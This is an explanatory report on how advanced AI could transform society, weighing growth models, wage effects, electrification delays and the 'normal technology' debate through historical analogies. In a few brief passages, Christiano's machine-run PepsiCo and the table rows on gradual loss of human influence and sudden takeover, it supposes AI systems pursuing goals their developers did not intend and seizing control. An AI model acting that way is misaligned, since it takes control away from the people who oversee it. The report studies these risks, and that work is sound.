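# How advanced AI could transform society, and the historical analogies used to judge each pathway

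## What are the main ways AI could change society, and what is a historical analogy for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques that let machines do work that would require intelligence in a person, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a program. Economists, historians and AI researchers who study how more advanced AI would change society mostly start with a pathway, meaning a causal route by which AI could produce a large and lasting change. They then look for something in the past that resembles it. Economists compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, scholars of war compare it to nuclear weapons, and writers on the media compare it to the printing press. Each comparison is a historical analogy, an argument that because a past episode resembles AI in some respect, AI will probably resemble it in another.

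People use historical analogies to judge how AI could change society because most of the changes they want to know about haven't happened yet. Different analogies lead to different predictions. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked, so someone who reasons from it expects slow and mostly welcome change. Someone who reasons from the Spanish conquests, in which Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire in about two years, expects fast and harmful change.

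Some of the change has already begun. By December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, writes and runs software, and checks the results. These systems can often finish programming work that would occupy a skilled engineer for a full day. They also produce original mathematics. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) lists several results from the middle of the year: in May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about 80 years old; in July Anthropic published two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes; and in August OpenAI published ten more new results. In software security, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, found that AI accounts for most of the extra flaws found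 in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two pieces of software on which much of the internet relies. The number of flaws that attackers actually exploit has grown much more slowly.

### Two early lists of pathways

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano listed three ways AI could change society: faster economic growth, lower wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. At the time, he gave human-level AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime.

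He thought economic growth would speed up at least tenfold, for two reasons. Machines that do research can develop better research machines, so each advance shortens the time to the next. And an economy that runs on machine labor can grow as fast as robots can build more robots, whereas today's workforce grows only as fast as people have children.

Christiano expected wages to fall, probably very far. A machine complements a worker when it makes the worker's labour more valuable, and substitutes for the worker when it does the work instead. Horses complemented carriages until engines replaced them, and he saw no reason why people would not be replaced too once machines could match them at everything. In the hopeful version of this future, people live well because they own some of the machines.

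Christiano argued that human values are at present the only force that pushes the world steadily towards a goal. Everything else, from asteroids to the growth of landfills, pushes it more or less at random. Machines that make decisions could become another force with goals. His example was PepsiCo, which serves human interests today because humans staff it and the law binds them. A PepsiCo managed entirely by machines might pursue profit as an end in itself, with a growing share of the world's resources behind it. He thought AI's effects on growth and wages were likely and, on balance, good for human welfare. He called the effect on values more speculative and probably bad, but thought it mattered most in the long run and was the one people had the best chance of preventing.

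In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone searched the research literature for effects that might still matter a century or more from now. They looked for effects that change the odds of global catastrophe or human extinction, permanently alter the course of history, or produce lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time and is hard to reverse. They identified five areas: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how a society produces information and decides what to believe) and values.

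Clarke and Whittlestone found a way for things to go well and a way for them to go badly in each area. AI might find cures, or it might help someone design a pathogen. Better translation could help states cooperate, while military systems that act faster than officers can follow could start a war by accident. Growth might cut poverty, or a small group might use AI to hold on to power indefinitely. Software could help people reason, or it could persuade them of whatever its owner wanted. People might steer the future more deliberately than ever before, or lose the ability to steer it. They thought the trends of the time looked worrying for conflict, power and beliefs, and left open how science and values would fare. They stressed that none of this requires AI to match humans in general ability.

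The two lists overlap less than one might expect. Both include values, but the survey has no heading for growth or wages, and Christiano's list has none for war or belief. The lists differ because Christiano looked for the biggest effects, while Clarke and Whittlestone looked for lasting ones. They set aside the argument that merely speeding up economic development has lasting effects, because they found it less certain.

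### How large a change?

Neither list settles how big the change would be, and estimates of its size depend heavily on the choice of precedent. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of technology that people often confuse. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the digital computer, spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, because many obstacles delay the use of an invention. Revolutionary technologies change the basic conditions of human life. Garfinkel finds their closest precedents in the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

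Garfinkel thinks AI is already becoming a general-purpose technology, and that whether it becomes a revolutionary one depends on whether it replaces human labour in most domains. A brilliant AI that still needed people for most tasks would therefore be comparable to electricity, while a less brilliant one that didn't might be comparable to farming. The size of a change is also a poor guide to leverage, the ability of people acting now to change the long-run outcome in a foreseeable direction. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Garfinkel doubts that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to make industrialisation turn out better for people today.

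Much of the literature has another term for AI on the largest scale, transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others have used the word for almost any noticeable effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear this up with three grades. Every grade requires practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity easily qualifies, since removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that a great many people would die. The grades differ in how broad the change is and how extreme:

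- Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance tools might be enough.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

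The labels are a little confusing because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top grade, not the grade with the same name. His usage is more common and more demanding.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether the grades of change arrive in order. Steam power led to a remaking of society, while nuclear weapons changed war but did not lead, at least directly, to anything broader. If radical change can come without a milder stage before it, there may be no warning. No single invention has clearly produced change of the top grade by itself, though clusters of inventions have. AI may be a partial exception, since the same underlying methods produce systems for language, vision and robot control.

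### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. A source case (here, a past episode) resembles a target case (here, AI) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one.

Resemblance alone is not enough to support a conclusion by analogy, as an example in the encyclopedia from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically like "has the same length as", among line segments. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third, and the same holds for lengths. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of equal length do, because this similarity has nothing to do with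 why swans flock.

The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore proposed two tests. In the past case there must be a clear connection between the shared feature and the outcome. And there must be no critical difference, which means a difference in something that the connection depends on. A usable historical analogy thus needs a past case, a shared feature, a mechanism that links the feature to an outcome, and only then an inference to AI. Here is a common one, from the steam engine:

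1. Steam power greatly raised productivity, but only after a substantial lag, as Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found.
2. AI shares a feature with steam: it has uses in many industries and still has much room to improve.
3. A technology of this kind yields little until people have built other things around it. On one standard dating, Britain's move from water power to large-scale use of coal came in 1770–1800, and steam reached textiles and railways in 1825–1850.
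4. So AI will raise productivity a great deal, and people will have to wait decades for it.

Many differences between steam engines and AI, such as running on coal rather than computer chips, don't affect this argument. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. People did all the building that steam required, at the speed at which people design mills, raise money and lay track. But an AI system can write the software that a firm needs to use AI, and may be able to plan the reorganisation too. If so, the delay could shrink a great deal, though it would probably not vanish, because getting permits, building things and earning trust would still take people time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could match the impact of electricity in a much shorter period because it plugs into existing computer systems.

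Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", not rapid productivity growth in the short run. If AI follows this pattern, its use in research matters most, and the expected result is a lasting rise in the pace of technical progress. The long delay before steam had large effects is then less relevant to AI.

An analogy can also support the more modest conclusion that an idea is worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including the colour of the light and the cracking noise. He knew that pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, guessed that it would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. Forecasters of AI often have similar analogies but no test they can run in advance, so how far to trust those analogies is a separate question.

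### Which episode goes with which pathway

AI has many analogies because it has many features. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Dafoe views AI in three ways, each with its own reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from. As a general-purpose technology, AI belongs with steam and electricity. As an information technology, it belongs with inventions that changed how people store and transmit knowledge. As an intelligence technology, it raises problems of control, which Dafoe compares most closely to the old political problem of keeping armies, parties and corporations in check.

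Each historical analogy tends to raise a particular concern. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, pairs nuclear technology with risk, the Industrial Revolution with the reorganisation of work, and fifty years of computing with continuity. The table lists the most important pairings for each pathway.

| Pathway | Episode used | Lesson usually drawn | Risk or benefit it brings forward |
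|---|---|---|---|
| Faster economic growth | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Growth has moved to a much higher rate before and could do so again | Benefit: far greater wealth |
| Diffusion of the gains through the economy | Electricity and computers | Large gains come long after the invention | Benefit: time to adapt. Risk: a long wait |
| Work and wages | Handloom weavers; horses | Machines can ruin a trade while the economy grows, or make a kind of labour unnecessary | Risk: falling wages and lost livelihoods |
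| Faster science | The past century of discovery | The same progress yields medicines and weapons, and laws lag behind both | Benefit: cures. Risk: new weapons with little time to prepare |
| Power between states | Nuclear weapons; electricity | One weapon can change relations between great powers; a general-purpose technology strengthens the states that use it well | Risk: arms races and war |
| Power within states | Two centuries in which states and employers needed ordinary people | People have political weight when the powerful depend on them | Risk: lasting rule by a few |
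| Gradual loss of human influence | Large companies and bureaucracies | Organisations can drift towards ends that the people in them did not choose | Risk: a future that nobody wanted |
| Sudden takeover by AI | The Spanish conquests in the Americas | A small group with better technology and strategy can defeat a far larger society | Risk: loss of control to misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend |
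| What people believe | Printing; radio | A new medium changes religion, politics and science in ways its inventors did not foresee | Benefit: wider knowledge. Risk: manipulation and lost trust |

The lessons in the table are the usual ones, and people dispute most of them. On work, for example, an IMF article (2025) points out that 200 years of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats AI as a continuation of that record and concludes that the case for stringent regulation is weak. The economist Anton Korinek, in Knowable Magazine, warns that human work could lose value and wages could fall even where jobs survive. They disagree about whether AI is comparable to the machines of the past 200 years, which the employment record alone cannot settle.

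Scholars who use an analogy don't always think it fits closely. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they readily accept that AI is software while bombs are physical objects, that AI advances much faster, and that private firms lead its development, whereas governments led the early nuclear programmes. Many still choose the comparison because of the scale of harm they fear, and they learn something when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. Others compare AI to printing because of printing's indirect effects. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* focuses on these, including the Reformation and the scientific method.

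The pathways also affect one another. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would follow if AI let industry expand very quickly. Authoritarian countries might grow faster than democracies, because they can reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. That faster growth could shift the balance of power towards them, perhaps decisively. This scenario involves both economic growth and power between states, and an economist and a scholar of war would probably compare it to different historical periods.

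## Could AI speed up economic growth as farming and industry did?

In 2019 the world produced about $74 trillion worth of goods and services, twice as much as in 2000, according to Open Philanthropy. Growth that fast is recent. Paul Christiano roughly estimates that ten thousand years ago, world output was growing at a rate that would take more than 1,500 years to double it. He puts the doubling time at about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 years in the 20th. If the doubling time has already fallen a hundredfold, it could perhaps fall again, and many people who expect AI to bring much faster growth start from this record.

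Some researchers see economic history as a few jumps, each to a much higher rate of growth, with steady growth in between. Others think growth has been speeding up all along, and that farming and industry are just where the acceleration is easiest to notice.

### A few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the version with jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years and fitted them with a handful of growth modes. In each mode the economy grows at one steady rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Hanson's preferred model has three:

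| Mode | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BCE | 909 years |
| Industry | About 2020 | 6.3 years |

Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. The date for industry looks odd because the change from farming to industry was gradual. In this model, the world economy of 2000, with a doubling time of about 15 years, was still partway through that change.

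Hanson pictured a jump in growth as starting with a small, fast-growing sector inside a large, slow-growing economy. At first the sector is too small to affect the total. Most such sectors slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps growing at the same rate until it makes up most of the economy, and from then on the whole economy grows at that rate.

Hanson calculated that if another jump raised the growth rate as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double about every two weeks. A later version of Hanson's paper suggests a doubling time of days. The date of such a jump is much harder to estimate. If each growth mode lasts until the economy has grown as much as it did under hunting or under farming, the next jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. A slightly different rule gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested the preferred model by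 fitting it only to data up to 1900. It predicted that world output would grow 22-fold over the next century, but output grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model put the switch to industry about 40 years too late.

Two or three past jumps in growth are very few cases from which to forecast another, and the forecast doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. Hanson mentioned computers that replace most human labour as one way a jump could happen, but the case for AI still has to explain how AI would speed up growth.

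### Growth that feeds on itself

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so a society that produced more food ended up with more people. More people had more ideas, and some of those led to more food. Ideas matter here because everyone can use the same one at once, while only one farmer can plough a given field.

Roodman (2020) studies this feedback in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, and a plain-language version for Open Philanthropy explains it with a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, so it rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has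 four times as much to reinvest, so all four rise by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each time.

This loop weakened over the past two centuries because families in richer countries had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. Economists usually describe such steady growth with models based on Robert Solow's, which assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates. Steady growth in the model follows from that assumption. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into every input, steady growth almost never occurs. He finds it harder to explain why growth has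 been so steady since 1820 than why it ever sped up.

AI could close the loop again, because people can build machines out of output. A textbook equation shows how:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When L hardly grows, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to work with it. If AI systems and robots can do all the work people do, they count as capital, and the equation becomes Y = A × K. Doubling capital then doubles output. If we ignore wear and tear, the economy grows at a rate of s × A, where s is the share of output that people invest.

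With this alone, growth may be much faster but doesn't accelerate. For the growth rate to keep rising, A has to rise with the size of the economy, as it would if richer societies did more research or machines did the research themselves. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds that economists' growth models typically predict explosive growth when they are changed so that capital can replace labour very effectively.

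### What hyperbolic growth would mean

Economists call growth hyperbolic if its rate rises as the economy gets larger, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The usual equation is:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

Here y is output, t is time and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^B, so B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If B is 0, size has no effect and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If B is above 0, each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^B, and the next doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long.

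Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from world output since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the last. If the current doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 13.7, 9.3, 6.4 and 4.4 years, and so on. These times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only 20 / (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years. Output would be a thousand times larger after 62 years and infinite a little over a year later.

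No real economy can produce infinite output, so Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working at some point, for example because inventions take time to spread. Output could still become enormous, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause. Output could also collapse, as it did in a simulation where Roodman added natural resources that production uses up. It rose sharply and then crashed as the resources ran out.

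Roodman also added random shocks to the equation, to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual world output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit. Starting from 2019, output in the median simulation reached infinity in 2047, and the estimated chance of growth never exploding was about 1 in 10^69. A probability that extreme isn't credible for an economy, because it assumes that one equation with fixed numbers governs all of history, past and future. Growth in recent decades is good evidence against that assumption.

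### Growth has left the curve

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted the same equation to 24 estimates of world population covering 2,000 years. They found that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Much as in the argument about ideas above, they reasoned that a denser population might grow faster instead of running into limits, because people can communicate and form coalitions to solve problems. Critics called the work "ridiculous" in letters to the journal *Science*, and the three defended their mathematics. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the curve tracked the real population well until about 1993.

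The date has now passed. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some social, biological or ecological limit to keep numbers down. That may well be right, but the curve still fitted two thousand years of data, held up for three decades after publication, and then failed because families chose to have fewer children.

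World output has left the hyperbolic path too, growing more slowly and steadily since about 1970 than the equation implies. Roodman checked this by fitting the model to the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's range of predictions. All four figures since 1990 came out low. If world output were following a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, it would double in about nine years from 2019 and would by now be more than 80% above its 2019 level. The actual increase has been far smaller.

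Productivity may be even further from the curve. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare whether productivity across many countries and periods is better described as growing by a constant percentage, as is usually assumed, or by a constant amount. The data strongly favour the constant amount, so the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. This corresponds to B = −1 in the equation above, with productivity in place of y.

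Extending the recent trend therefore does not lead to explosive growth. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that this one may be a pause of a century or so. The argument from AI is stronger because it includes a reason for the pause to end. If the feedback loop weakened when higher output stopped increasing the population, machines that do people's work could restore it.

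### How good are the ancient numbers?

Some researchers doubt that growth was ever hyperbolic. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence for hyperbolic growth before modern times and found very little. The best-known study in this field, by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, uses population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded data sets, which include estimates from radiocarbon dating, are if anything slightly at odds with a hyperbolic trend.

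Garfinkel accepts that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long acceleration. Farming societies got almost all their energy from plants and animals, and goods and messages travelled at the speed of wind or horses. Most people were poor, uneducated and unfree, and organised research played almost no part in growth. All this changed within a few centuries, which could be enough to move an economy from one growth rate to a much higher one.

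Christiano agreed that the population figures for the year 1 are too rough to use, and they strongly affect whether growth appears to have accelerated. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period. That is much more plausible, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears.

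Christiano still didn't think jumps should be the default. A model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better whether or not it's true. In Hanson's results, a model with four growth modes missed the data by 1.8% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, but it had far more numbers to adjust. Christiano also pointed out that growth since 1500, the only period with decent data, rose over centuries and doesn't look like one clean step. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look like that too, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably gave population an unusual boost during those centuries.

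Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. In Kremer's version, B is 1 and the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. But any B above 0 means accelerating growth and, if it continues, infinite output, so evidence against B = 1 doesn't rule out acceleration with a smaller B. Using population data up to 1700, for example, Garfinkel found that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value but is compatible with both steady growth and considerable acceleration. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is just outside the range, though it comes from a different series that runs up to 2019.

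Roodman was open to the idea that growth came in bursts. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine in ten of the paths simulated from earlier data alone, which suggests that 19th-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. But growth in bursts doesn't make another acceleration unlikely. Hanson's model consists entirely of bursts and predicts a more extreme future than most hyperbolic curves do.

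This exchange supports only a fairly modest conclusion. Christiano summarized the historical evidence for a coming acceleration, taken alone, as "maybe, maybe not". Still, the next century need not grow like the last one, because the growth rate has changed greatly at least once before, and probably twice. History can't show whether AI will cause the next change, so it's more useful to look closely at one acceleration with good data and ask what drove it.

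### What happened in Britain

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much output an economy gets from a given amount of land, labour and capital. Most of this period has no national accounts, so they infer productivity from wages and population, which historians know fairly well.

The amount of land in England is fixed, so when the population grows, each worker has less land to work with and wages fall unless productivity rises. After the Black Death of 1348 killed a large part of the population, wages rose, and the size of the rise shows how strongly the two are linked. For more than three centuries, the relationship between wages and population stayed the same, which means productivity did not change. By 1630, both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that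 they began to rise together, which could only happen if workers were producing more from the same land.

Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity in England didn't grow before 1600, grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. This looks more like a sudden start than a long acceleration, but they note that the extremely slow growth implied by Kremer's figures for 1200 to 1500 is within their margin of error. Even the best English data are therefore too imprecise to distinguish zero growth from very slow growth.

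Their finding about land is more useful for thinking about AI. Between 1740 and 1860 the population of England rose from 6 million to almost 20 million, and the stock of capital also grew quickly. Rents rose only modestly, though they would have soared if land had remained as important as before. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the weight of land in production (the percentage by which output rises when land rises by 1%) fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. They attribute this to coal and steam, because energy that had come from land, as firewood or fodder for horses, now came from mines.

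The lower the weight of land, the more output rises when labour and capital are added. At a weight of 0.54, doubling both on the same land raises output by about 38%. At 0.29, it raises output by about 64%. When Bouscasse and colleagues hold the weight of land fixed in their model, they get productivity growth of 16% a decade in the early industrial period, compared with 5% when the weight can change. Most of the apparent burst of productivity then comes from needing less land. They call land before industrialisation a "severe bottleneck" that the steam engine removed.

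### Does AI replace a comparable input?

The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* applies this finding to AI. It divides Britain's growth into two stages. From 1600 to 1800, cities and early industry grew, but land held them back. Then steam let people replace land quickly, and growth accelerated. The essay compares the first stage to the period from about 1970 to 2022, when software and the internet grew but the supply of human labour held the economy back. It suggests that AI may now let people replace labour quickly, as steam did with land.

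The comparison holds in one important way, because investment can't quickly produce more labour today, just as it couldn't quickly produce more land in 1750. An economy that needed far fewer people for each unit of output would be free of that limit. AI agents already do some of programmers' work, so this replacement has begun.

But the English data don't fully support the essay's claim that replacing land would by itself have been enough to produce the take-off. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute a large part of the take-off to this substitution, but they also find that productivity growth more than doubled. The farming revolution doesn't fit the pattern, as the essay acknowledges, because farming raised productivity enormously without making land any less important. That weakens the case for treating farming and industry as two examples of the same thing, an assumption Hanson's forecast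 of a third jump depends on.

Labour may also be harder to replace than land was. Steam took over one main job that land had done, which was supplying energy. People do many different jobs, and some of those that AI can't do may turn out to be weak links, tasks that are essential to production and hard to improve. Even steam only halved the weight of land in production. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.6, roughly the share of income that goes to workers in rich countries. Doubling capital alone then raises output by about 32%. If AI halved the weight of labour, the same doubling would raise output by about 62%, but each new machine would still add less than the one before. Explosive growth would need either a much more complete replacement of labour than Britain's replacement of land, or enough technical progress to make up the difference.

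So far, AI's replacement of human labour barely shows in the statistics. Labour's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s, as the essay points out, and the AI sector is growing fast but is still a small part of the economy. The sector also employs many people to design chips, run the factories that make them, and build data centres and power plants. If AI systems did half the world's work but their supply chain still needed plenty of people, labour would go on limiting growth. Even if the supply chain needed no people, the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations would still limit growth. The essay therefore predicts a gradual effect on growth, even if AI speeds up its own development dramatically.

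If the AI sector did stop depending on labour, the effect on growth could appear quite suddenly. In the exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. While it's tiny, nobody would notice it in overall growth figures. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about five percentage points a year to growth, and a year or two later about ten. Growth figures would therefore give very little warning. A better early sign would be the share of the AI sector's costs that goes to wages across its supply chain, from power stations and chip factories to the firms that sell the software. Researchers could estimate that today, one industry at a time, but the essay's writer knows of no serious attempt to do so.

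## Will the gains take decades, as they did with electricity and computers?

Even if AI eventually speeds up growth, the gains could be slow to arrive. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American manufacturing did not become much more productive until the 1920s. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to this delay, so its cause matters.

### How factories electrified

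*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine in most 19th-century factories. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

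Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most early users put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. From the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. Later, firms gave each machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

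Firms that drove their machines in groups typically cut their coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time moving materials. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

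The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he noted that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took about two more decades to reach 50%. The table shows the spread of motors alongside Devine's figures for productivity in American manufacturing, indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
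|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | About 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in manufacturing rose 12% in the 1910s and 72% in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also recovered in the 1920s. By comparing whole industries, David estimated that the growth in motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of factories in North Carolina, explains that electricity's effects on individual plants have been hard to measure because the original census records were lost.

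Factory owners were slow to switch for several reasons. In the early years, large amounts of electricity were expensive or unavailable. Giving each machine its own motor required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the machines in groups, because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load. An old factory that still worked was also costly to replace, so owners mostly adopted the new layouts when they put up new buildings. Some people still defended group drive in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its old shafts until 1962.

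### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's paper was partly a reply to this observation, which economists call the Solow paradox. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was about as far in time from Edison's light bulb and first power stations as people in 1990 were from the first microprocessor. Anyone who judged electricity by the statistics of 1900 would have missed nearly all of its later effects.

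David turned out to be partly right. Output per hour in American business had grown about 1.5% a year since the mid-1970s. From 1995 to about 2004 it grew nearly 3% a year, and much of the increase came from firms that made computers or used them heavily. Then growth fell back to about its old rate. The gains from electricity lasted longer. According to Devine, output per hour in manufacturing grew 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953, compared with 1.3% before.

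The computer boom was therefore late, as the comparison with electricity suggests, but it was also short. The Stanford economist Charles Jones draws a more pessimistic lesson in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet did not raise this long-run rate. Perhaps great inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI is the next one.

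### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will follow this pattern is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal", they mean that AI has to pass through the same stages as other technologies before it affects the economy, and that something slows it down at each stage. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

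**Invention** produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Progress can be fast, but researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas. Much of what an AI system would need to know about the world also isn't written down, so it has to learn by trying things, and errors can be expensive.

**Innovation** turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. A model that usually succeeds is impressive in a demonstration but may be useless in a product that must always work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

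**Diffusion** is the adoption of the products. People first have to learn to use them, and then organisations have to change their rules, jobs and routines. Narayanan and Kapoor think this takes decades wherever mistakes are dangerous, just as it took decades to redesign factories for electricity.

The argument that the gains will take decades doesn't require AI to stop improving, so a new model, however good, can't do much to refute it. It could be refuted by evidence that firms and public institutions are reorganising around AI in a few years instead of a few decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, calls it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. It also describes the essay's view as almost tautological, but worth stating because people who expect superintelligence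 disagree with it.

### Is AI spreading faster?

Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the supposed speed limits on AI adoption were already failing, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to set a policy.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by the blogger oliviahelens, makes some of the same points with later evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compared the uptake of AI with that of the personal computer, but she thinks social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades, are closer comparisons. She also points to programming, where they expected people to keep doing much of the work of turning models into products. But by 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

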